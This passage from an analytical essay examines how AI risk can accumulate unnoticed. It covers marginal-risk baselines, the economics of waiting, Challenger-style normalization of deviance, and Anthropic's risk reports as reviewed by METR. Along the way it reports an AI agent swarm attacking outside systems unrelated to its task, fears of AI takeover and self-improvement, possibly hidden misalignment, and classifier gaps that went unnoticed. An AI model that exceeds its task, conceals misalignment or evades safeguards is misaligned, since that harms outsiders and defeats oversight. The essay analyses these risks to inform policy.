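| 20 | 0.5 points | 10.0% | −3.10 | 66.3% |

Step 20 is worth −3.1, and a plan to take all 20 steps is worth about −12.3 at the start, but the evaluator believes that every release is worth about 0.8.

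An evaluator who added up the increases from all 20 approvals would still understate the total risk. Twenty increases of half a point sum to 10 points, which is the risk of step 20 alone. Each increase also applies at every later step, so the company takes the first half-point of risk 20 times, the second 19 times, and so on. That makes 210 half-points, which compound over the 20 steps to a cumulative risk of about 66%.

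This evaluator resembles Tenenbaum and Raffman's amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets all the earlier steps, thinks an accident caused his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. Unlike the ordinary self-torturer, he seems rational even as he works his way up to agony, because he doesn't know he is in a series. An evaluator who resets the baseline chooses to take the amnesiac's view, since the records of earlier releases still exist but have no effect on the decision.

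The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that marginal risk is the right way to assess greater openness, but warned of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many slight increases lead people to release something unacceptably dangerous. The 2026 edition warned that risks can compound over successive releases, "even if the marginal risk associated with each release appears acceptable". This can happen even if nobody becomes more tolerant of risk. In the table, the evaluator applies the same standard at step 20 as at step 1.

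People may also become more tolerant of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that marginal risk can contribute to a slippery slope on which people accept "progressively worse and more dangerous models". An evaluator who once refused an increase of one point might later allow it. The paper also argues against comparing a new frontier model with every available model, because some widely distributed models lack adequate safeguards. If the most dangerous model on the market sets the baseline, one careless release lowers the standard for every developer.

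A baseline can also move without anyone resetting it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves its most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, but the best closed models keep improving, and the 2026 international report put the best open ones less than a year behind. An open model that would have qualified for those checks one year may therefore not qualify the next, although it is just as dangerous if someone removes its safeguards.

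### Smaller steps at the same speed

A developer can also pass a marginal test by dividing a large step into small ones. Suppose a regulator refuses any release that adds more than one percentage point of risk, and a company's plans for the year would raise the risk from 2% to 4%. A single release would fail the test, but four quarterly releases that add half a point each would all pass, and the risk would still reach 4% by the end of the year.

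Dividing one large release into four smaller ones might even increase the total risk. If each release carries its own chance of catastrophe, as in the worked example, the four together carry a risk of about 12%, compared with 4% for the single large one. Small steps do give people a chance to notice trouble before the next step, but they would pass the marginal test even if nobody learned anything between them.

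Vague tests are especially easy to pass in this way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to look at least for "substantial" increases in marginal risk, and defines substantial as more than detectable. A developer could stay below such a threshold indefinitely by releasing models often enough, and a company that improves its product every few weeks for commercial reasons would do so by accident. A limit on how much risk may rise in a year would solve the problem of divided steps, but total risk could still grow every year unless it were also limited.

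Some critics reject the moral reasoning behind marginal risk. They imagine a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argue that another laboratory's equal carelessness would not excuse its managers. This is surely right, but a correct calculation of marginal risk would not excuse them either. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the second laboratory raises the monthly risk from 1% to 1.99%, adding nearly a full percentage point. The comparison is a valid objection to people who say "others are doing it too" without calculating the risk they add.

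A harder criticism to answer is that when every developer treats the risk from the others as part of the baseline, no one considers what would happen if they all stopped. Even if each developer correctly measures the risk it adds, the total may be a risk that none of them would have chosen.

### When marginal risk is the right measure

Marginal risk is the right measure when the existing danger will remain whatever the decision-maker does. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open model that provides biological information already available on Wikipedia. Withholding the model would leave the information available but deprive people of the model's benefits, such as letting researchers study it or small organizations adapt it to neglected languages. An evaluator who considered only the information's total danger would block the release without protecting anyone. Judging the release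 by its marginal risk is what the 2025 international report meant by keeping restrictions proportionate to the risk.

The same defense applies to capabilities that earlier open models have spread. Nobody can recall those models, so their risk is now part of the baseline, however unwise the original releases were. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observes that a new model adds very little risk if it merely reproduces what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere. But this is hard to establish, because most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines, according to the same framework. A claim of low marginal risk may therefore rest on little more than an impression.

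The defense fails for the evaluator in the worked example because the company there can stop without risk. If it declines step 20, the risk is zero, so the step adds the full 10%. The evaluator got half a percentage point by comparing step 20 with step 19, although nobody was proposing to repeat step 19. That was a mistake under the 2026 report's definition of marginal risk as the *counterfactual* increase in risk, which is the difference between the risk if the developer goes ahead and the risk if it doesn't.

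How much of the existing risk would remain after a refusal depends on the kind of decision. Nearly all of it would remain if a developer declined to publish another open model similar to existing ones. A company can withdraw a closed model it has in service, so it cannot treat that model's risk as fixed. If training a more powerful model creates a new danger of losing control, the existence of weaker models does not justify counting only the difference in risk.

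Even a correct comparison can mislead if it covers too short a time. Suppose an open-weight release adds only half a percentage point to the risk, but adds it in every future period because nobody can take the model back. With a loss of 40, the release adds about 0.2 to the expected loss in each period. If it brings a single gain of 1, the added losses outweigh that gain after about five periods, but an evaluator who counts only the first period will approve the release.

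## Waiting for better evidence

A company or government that measures every risk correctly may still put off acting because it expects to know more next year. Economists studied decisions that permanently destroy something and worked out when expecting to learn more is a good reason to wait.

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road is worth 60 and the forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth 20 or 90. The forest is worth 55 on average, so planners who use the average will build the road and expect a gain of 5. If they wait until they know the forest's value, they will build only if it is 20. They then gain 40 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 20 on average. The difference of 15 is the *option value*, the gain from keeping a choice open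 until more is known. The planners should wait if they would lose less than 15 by delaying.

Henry (1974) proved that people who replace uncertain amounts with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk, and called this the "irreversibility effect". Arrow and Fisher (1974) similarly concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that people who take account of what they may learn later will be more cautious about irreversible development than people who don't. For example, planners who cut down a forest cannot get it back, so keeping it for another year leaves them both options.

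### Two kinds of irreversible mistake

Henry's planners wait by leaving the forest alone. In AI policy, "waiting for evidence" usually means delaying mitigation while developers keep building, so Arrow and Fisher's conclusion doesn't automatically support it.

But mitigation can be irreversible too. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared the work on forests with research by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on business investment. A firm that cannot recover the cost of a factory may do better to wait until it knows whether the factory will be profitable. A government considering an AI law is in a similar position, since companies cannot recover what they spend complying with a law that turns out to be useless, and patients cannot get back the years they lose if the law delays a cure.

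A catastrophe is irreversible in a more serious way than a sunk cost. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so prevention has to come first. The permanent loss from acting too late therefore counts against waiting, even though the sunk cost of acting too early favors it.

An example shows how to weigh one against the other. Suppose an AI danger is real with probability 0.3, and acting now costs 10. Waiting a year reveals the truth. If the danger is not real, the decision-maker pays nothing. If it is real, acting then costs 20, but with probability q the chance to act has passed and the loss is 100. The average cost of waiting is

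0.3 × [20 × (1 − q) + 100 × q] = 6 + 24q

Waiting has a lower expected loss than acting now only if q, the chance of being too late, is below 1/6. If the decision-maker is certain to get another chance, waiting reduces the expected loss from 10 to 6. If q is 1/4, waiting raises it to 12, so the decision-maker should act now.

The threshold changes quickly with the probability that the danger is real:

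| Probability that the danger is real | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 16.7% |
| 40% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0% |

Two people who differ only over whether the danger is 20% or 40% likely can therefore disagree about waiting. The size of the loss also matters. If being too late means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, and the danger is again 30% likely, waiting is better only if q is below about 1.4%.

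Waiting is also worthwhile only if it is likely enough to produce the evidence. Suppose the decision-maker will certainly still be able to act after a year, but will learn the truth by then only with probability r. If it learns nothing, it should act anyway, because the loss from acting then is 20, compared with an average loss of 30 from never acting. The average loss from waiting is therefore 6r + 20(1 − r), so waiting is better than acting now only if r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

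A series of sensible delays can go wrong. Suppose q is 10%, acting now costs 10, and the decision-maker is sure that the answer will come within a year. Waiting costs 8.4 on average, so it waits. The year passes without an answer, and acting now costs 20. If the cost will double again next year and the decision-maker is still sure that the answer is a year away, waiting costs 13.8 on average, so it waits again. After a second year without an answer, acting costs 40, which is more than the average loss of 30 from doing nothing. Acting without proof is no longer worth it, although it clearly was at the start. The decision-maker did the arithmetic correctly both times, but relied on a wrong forecast of when the evidence would arrive. A more careful decision-maker would have trusted the forecast less after the first year.

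### How waiting becomes procrastination

People also delay when they have nothing to learn by waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), imagine someone who has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's movie. The movies get better every week, so the person loses 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of enjoyment, depending on the Saturday. The person always gives future losses only half the weight of present ones.

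On the first Saturday, writing the report requires a sacrifice of 3, while writing it next week feels like a sacrifice of only 2.5, so the person puts it off, intending to write it next week. The next Saturday, the choice is between a sacrifice of 5 now and one that feels like 4, and the Saturday after that, between 8 and 6.5. The person puts the report off each time and ends up making a sacrifice of 13.

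Someone who has the same bias but foresees it does better. They know that on the third Saturday they would put the report off until the last one. On the second Saturday, they are therefore choosing between losing 5 now and losing 13 on the last Saturday, and the 13 feels like 6.5, so they write the report. They still delay by one week, because on the first Saturday they can count on writing it on the second. Someone without the bias would write it immediately and lose 3.

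Even a tiny bias can do a lot of harm to someone who does not foresee it. O'Donoghue and Rabin credit George Akerlof with an earlier model (1991) of a person who puts off a task repeatedly, each time believing they will do it tomorrow. In Akerlof's model, the person gives too much weight to burdens that fall today. Suppose a task takes effort worth 100, effort today feels 2% greater than it is, and each day of delay does harm worth 1. Doing the task today feels like 102 and doing it tomorrow looks like 101, so the person waits. The comparison is the same every day, and after 100 days the total harm from delay equals the effort the task takes.

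The person O'Donoghue and Rabin describe has a deadline, but nothing forces an AI company or a government to carry out a mitigation by a certain date. Large mitigations also come in stages. In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (2002), O'Donoghue and Rabin found that people who do not foresee their own delays may put real effort into starting a project and never finish it if the later stages are harder. A safety program can easily follow this pattern, since writing a policy is much easier than holding back a finished model.

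Foresight does not always help. In another of the 1999 examples, the person has a ticket for one of four weekly movies, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order. Someone who does not foresee their impatience waits until the third week and sees the movie worth 8. Someone who does foresee it expects to give in during the third week, so they see no point in waiting in the second week, and therefore none in the first, and they use the ticket on the movie worth 3. Releasing an AI model is more like using the ticket than like writing the report, because the rewards come first. A company that expects to give in to commercial pressure next year has less reason to resist it this year.

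These models describe individuals, and companies and governments may not behave the same way. Organizations have their own reasons to give the present too much weight, such as quarterly results and elections. But a company may also delay because acting now would cost more than acting later, and an outsider who sees only the delay can't easily tell which reason explains it.

### Why evidence about AI comes late

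The difficulty of choosing when to control a new technology is called the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the version that policymakers face with AI. Measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but conclusive evidence may come too late to prevent harm. A United Nations scientific panel described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

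The evidence is slow to arrive for several reasons. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December 2026, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé note that historical evidence is scarce, that models change quickly, and that a model's behavior in tests does not always predict its behavior in use. Researchers may know that a model can help with certain hacking tasks without being able to estimate how many more attacks there will be. AI companies also know more about their models than governments do.

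In the worked example, slow evidence lowers r and fast progress raises q, and both make waiting less attractive. But the same uncertainty makes it harder to design a mitigation that works, and recognizing this dilemma isn't enough to decide when to act.

### Amodei on the pause that did not happen

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements while missing the most important dangers. Anthropic settled on transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Legislators could use that information to write better laws later. This is a sensible use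 of option value because legislators learn more while they wait.

Amodei's position changed quickly in 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that much stronger government action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", and recommended limited rules in the meantime. By June, he thought the risks had clearly arrived, and his main example was the cybersecurity danger from Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview. He now wanted mandatory testing by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous models. In September, he went further and called for *pacing*, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development.

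Amodei (2026) also explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had not wanted to slow down earlier. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn about the risks of later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and he believes that even one or two extra years of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

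Two developments had persuaded Amodei that the time was also needed. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

On a favorable reading, waiting worked as intended. Amodei wrote in January that stronger action would require stronger evidence, and within eight months he thought the evidence had arrived and changed his mind. Anthropic later delayed its own training, so it was still possible to slow down. His argument about research is also plausible. If the public and the industry will tolerate only one long pause, it should come when researchers can learn the most from it, and a pause to study the models of 2023 might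 have exhausted that tolerance for little benefit.

On an unfavorable reading, people can make this argument at any early step. Researchers will nearly always learn less about dangerous models from today's models than from next year's. In 2028, someone could say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to justify a pause. The argument doesn't specify when waiting should end, and in this case it took alarming events to end the wait.

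Extra time also has uses other than research on models. Amodei himself writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and the public could have deliberated in 2023. In June, he complained that Congress can take several years to act, and worried that early government measures were at least a year behind the technology. If a law takes years to pass, work on it has to begin years before it is needed, when the evidence is still weak. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious before the two countries negotiate.

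Amodei could reply that hardly anyone in power would have listened. He recalls that it was hard to convince policymakers of anything beyond a hands-off approach while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. That may well be true, but it would show only that a pause was unlikely in 2023, not that it would have been useless.

Amodei's judgment about 2023 therefore seems reasonable for alignment research but weaker for laws and international agreements, which take a long time to prepare regardless of what the models can do. The same difficulty recurred in 2026. In June, he wrote that the most powerful AI systems might soon be as dangerous as nuclear materials and require stricter measures, but that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Three months later, he asked the whole industry to slow down. In November, he still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".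 Each position may have been right given the evidence at the time, but each time the next stronger measure also seemed premature.

Readers could more easily tell sound judgment from procrastination if he had said in advance what evidence would be enough. "Imminent, concrete danger" is too vague a standard, since one reader could think the warnings of 2025 had already met it and another could wait for a disaster.

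It also matters who judges the evidence, because a chief executive who decides whether it is strong enough also decides whether the company must bear the cost of acting on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These circumstances don't show that his timing was wrong.

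### Going slowly while learning

A society can adopt a technology gradually while it learns how harmful the technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled this approach and found that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later.

If a technology's possible damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, even though waiting means giving up more of its benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman think damage may grow this way because misuse does more harm when a technology is more capable. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favor a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

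In this model, society waits as Henry's planners do, by holding back from the risky activity while it learns. But the model is about adopting AI, and slow adoption gives little protection against an AI system that escapes during training or testing. Slow adoption could also delay the evidence if some harms appear only once a technology is widely used.

Another way to deal with uncertainty is to prepare for harm without knowing exactly what it will be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the most neglected defense against AI risks is society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, and that resilience must become central. They expect capable models to remain widely available, and they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They therefore criticize AI executives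 and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for focusing on capabilities, which the opponents mainly want to slow. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake.

They also disagree with many forecasters about how close AI is to improving itself. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it, so this result doesn't refute Amodei. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which could make waiting less dangerous by giving people earlier warning.

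Resilience can also make waiting safer. If preparations in the worked example lower the loss for being too late from 100 to 50, waiting is better when q is below 44%, instead of only below 17%, leaving aside what the preparations cost. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé recommend a similar approach, in which governments reduce weak points, keep harm from spreading and stay able to adapt. This approach suits dangers such as cyberattacks, where better defenses are useful whether the attacks come from AI or from people. It helps much less against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. A developer could also treat society's preparations as one more reason to go ahead.

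## Taking past safety as a sign of future safety

A developer that has released many AI models without a catastrophe can cite its record as a reason to release the next one. The record is evidence of safety, but it is weaker than people tend to assume. Suppose every release carries the same unknown risk of catastrophe and the first 30 go well. If the risk were 9.5% per release, there would still be a 5% chance of 30 safe releases. Statisticians usually rule out only risks that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the record is compatible with any risk up to about 9.5% per release.

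The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a best guess of the risk instead of an upper limit. If every level of risk from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at the start, the chance of disaster at the next step after n safe ones is 1/(n + 2). After 30 safe steps, that is 1/32, or about 3%.

| Safe steps so far | Highest risk per step compatible with the record | Laplace's estimate for the next step |
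|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Laplace's starting assumption is pessimistic because it treats a 90% risk as just as likely as a 1% risk. Someone who starts with more definite beliefs will learn something different from the same record. In the earlier example, current training methods are equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2% risk per step. Thirty safe steps lower the chance that the methods are dangerous only from 50% to 35%, because a company using dangerous methods would still have a 55% chance of getting through 30 steps. It would take 146 safe steps to bring the chance that the methods are dangerous below 5%.

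### When the next step is not like the last

These calculations all assume that the risk stays the same. If each new model is more capable than the one before, the earlier steps are not samples of the next step's risk, and even Laplace's estimate can be far too low.

Suppose the risk starts out tiny, doubles with every step and reaches 20% at step 31. A company then has an 81% chance of completing the first 30 steps safely. If it does, it might estimate from its record that the next step carries a risk of about 3%, and it would seem able to rule out anything above 9.5%, but the true figure is 20%. When a risk doubles each time, the next step is about as dangerous as all the previous steps combined. Bostrom's story of the AI that behaves better and better in its sandbox is an extreme case, in which the risk jumps at a point that can't be predicted from the record.

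Risks can also fall with experience. By 1986, the main engines of NASA's space shuttle had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but 13 of those failures came in the first half of that time. Engineers had found and fixed many of the early faults, so the average failure rate over the whole period overstated the engines' risk by 1986. AI safeguards could improve in the same way. A clean record can't show whether the risk is rising or falling, so anyone who relies on it needs another reason to think the next step resembles the earlier ones.

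### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger took off on January 28, 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000.

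The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Twenty-four safe flights could not justify that confidence, because they were compatible with a risk of almost 12% per flight. Even if the engineers were right, NASA had a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of other solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

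Feynman added that a machine with a substantial chance of failing will usually show trouble first. The shuttle had done so for more than four years. Each of its two booster rockets consisted of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. The Rogers Commission and the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced how the standard changed:

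- In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded one of the primary rings. Engineers looked for a cause, changed the putty that protected the joint, and went on flying.
- In 1984, erosion appeared again. Engineers now argued that it limited itself, because the jet of gas would stop once pressure had built up in the joint, and that the ring would still seal after losing much more rubber. Erosion became something they expected and accepted within limits.
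- In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found that gas had blown past primary rings and left soot behind them. They accepted this too, partly because the secondary ring was there as a backup.
- In April 1985, a primary ring failed to seal and gas eroded the secondary ring behind it. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the problem, and then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

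On the evening before that launch, forecasters predicted freezing temperatures. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be slow to seal and recommended against launching below 53°F, the ring temperature at the January 1985 launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that his side had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. After 24 flights, the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to stop the launch, and they had no data from one that cold.

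They had better data than they used. They mainly discussed flights with damaged rings, which included a warm launch as well as the cold one, so temperature seemed to make no clear difference. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights with ring temperatures of 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. The safe flights were useful evidence, but only when compared with the damaged ones to show when the shuttle was safe.

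### How a warning became a safety margin

The worst erosion on the January 1985 flight had gone a third of the way through the O-ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers use this term for spare strength in a design that is working as intended. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times deeper on the next one. NASA had a formula for predicting the depth, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice what it predicted.

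NASA also changed what counted as a failure, and a record that is clean only because someone redefined failure is no evidence of safety. Feynman found that turbine blades in the shuttle's engines had cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. American aviation rules counted such a crack as a failure, and certification was supposed to require test engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engines in service. NASA instead set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds, when it had already seen a crack. Eventually, people argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that the blades might in fact be safe, since three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken.

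Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. People depart from a safety standard, no disaster follows, and they come to treat the departure as normal. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. They had followed NASA's procedures, and engineers had supported most of the earlier decisions with tests and calculations. Feynman was harsher on the managers, writing that they exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". If Vaughan is right, Challenger closely fits the claim about AI, because competent people reached a disaster through decisions that each seemed acceptable at the time. If managers were deceiving themselves or others, it fits less well, although the engineers who approved the earlier flights may still have gradually come to accept departures from the standard.

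On February 1, 2003, seventeen years after the Challenger accident, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven people. The cause was a piece of insulating foam that had damaged its wing during launch. NASA's original requirements did not allow foam to come off and strike the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had suitable pictures, and that people had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. *Mission out of Control* (2024), a presentation about the accident, describes managers as convinced, with little corroboration, that a foam strike "was not and could not be a concern". The board saw echoes of Challenger in this history. NASA had redesigned the booster joints after 1986, but people there later applied the same kind of reasoning to the foam.

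### Experiments on near misses and gradual change

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, events in which only chance prevented a failure. In one experiment, participants rated the manager of a space mission about as highly after a near miss as after a plain success, though the manager made the same decisions in every version of the story.

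In another experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover day by day, with payoffs that depended on their performance, and had to decide whether to drive when bad weather might wreck its wheels. According to Dillon and Tinsley's published materials, the two groups got the same briefing, except that one group's ended with a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risk, although it had little reason to think that driving was safer, since both groups had the same estimates of wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley explain the result by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that near misses make people feel safer because they look like successes.

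A simulation with small payoffs may exaggerate how careless people would be with lives at stake. The effect also depends on how people interpret what happened. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) reproduces the summary of a later paper by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more willing to protect themselves when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The O-ring damage of 1985 could be seen either way, and NASA treated it as a disaster that did not occur.

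In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman asked participants to approve or reject other people's estimates of how much money was in a jar of pennies. For some participants, the estimates became inflated little by little over many rounds, and for others they jumped to the inflated level all at once. Across four studies, participants objected less often when the dishonesty grew gradually, partly because they did not notice it. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in papers other than this one. Gino denies the misconduct, but anyone relying on this paper should want an independent replication.

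The penny experiment doesn't explain Challenger very well, because NASA's engineers noticed the erosion, measured it and reported it. Their mistake was misinterpreting it. Failing to notice a risk is a more likely mistake in AI when the risk grows slowly across many models and nobody compares the newest model with one from two years earlier.

### How much the accidents prove

Drift is easy to see after a disaster, because investigators know which of the many documents mattered and can arrange them into a series that seems to lead straight to the accident. In 1985, the O-rings were one of many known problems with the shuttle, and most of the others never killed anyone. Someone who studies only accidents will find normalized deviance behind many of them, but can't tell from those cases how often normalized deviance leads to an accident.

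Most deviations end harmlessly, and some deserve to become normal because the original standard was stricter than necessary. An organization that stopped for every departure from its rules would never launch or release anything. But a deviation that is harmless 99 times out of 100 carries a 1% risk, and people who see it end harmlessly dozens of times will naturally conclude that it is safe. Foam came off on many flights before it destroyed Columbia. Feynman's test is more useful than counting harmless occasions. He warned that a danger that has not yet led to catastrophe may do so next time "unless it is completely understood". Engineers who have seen damage always stop at a certain depth have a good reason to continue only if they can explain why it occurs and why it must stop there.

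Some organizations seem to avoid the problem. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied "high-reliability organizations", such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run dangerous operations all day with very few serious accidents. People in these organizations treat small failures as signs that something larger may be wrong. In American aviation, pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially and usually avoid punishment for unintentional violations. NASA itself has run that reporting system since 1976, so even an organization that learns from other people's near misses can ignore its own.

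Managers can influence how much people report. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News) describes research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA recorded near misses better and used them more when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of a project. Columbia flew in a period when people reported few near misses. A drop in reported near misses can therefore mean that an organization has become safer or that it has stopped looking for them, and a summary for executives looks the same either way.

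High reliability shows that drift is avoidable, but it may be hard to reproduce in AI. Air traffic controllers handle huge numbers of similar flights, and a near miss between two planes is a small version of the accident they want to prevent. AI developers produce a few models a year, each different from the last, and a small failure in one may have little in common with the way a much stronger model would fail. A long record without accidents can also hide serious problems. The American nuclear arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of alarming close calls from which the military had often failed to learn.

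### When AI is safe because it is not capable enough

AI companies now publish arguments that their models are safe, based partly on past experience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might be severely misaligned without its knowledge. It claims that experience with earlier models makes this unlikely in the current ones. The company also relies on evidence from its training methods and from tests of the models, and acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Earlier models may therefore be a poor guide to current ones.

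METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, reviewed this part of Anthropic's argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change.

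Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but only while models remain unable to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause one, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that it would get past the safeguards if it tried. The total risk is the product of these, 0.05%. If the next model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk is 5%, a hundred times higher, even though the company's alignment methods and safeguards are just as good as before.

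A developer can learn very little about those methods and safeguards from the weaker models' record. If 30 models each had an independent 1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, there would be a 74% chance of no catastrophe even if all of them were hostile and no safeguard worked. Weak models can still show bad tendencies through smaller failures, as in the AI security incidents of 2026, so a developer can learn much more from a list of those failures than from the absence of a catastrophe.

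A gap in the safeguards can also go unnoticed while nothing bad happens. The security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively adopted a less favorable assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who judged the filters during those months by the lack of a disaster would have thought they were working.

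Official estimates of the risk from misalignment have changed slowly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for raising it, since a company that simply extrapolated from its clean record would have lowered it.

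The evidence that capabilities are limited has weakened faster than the ratings suggest. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because other evidence indicated that the models were not capable enough, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

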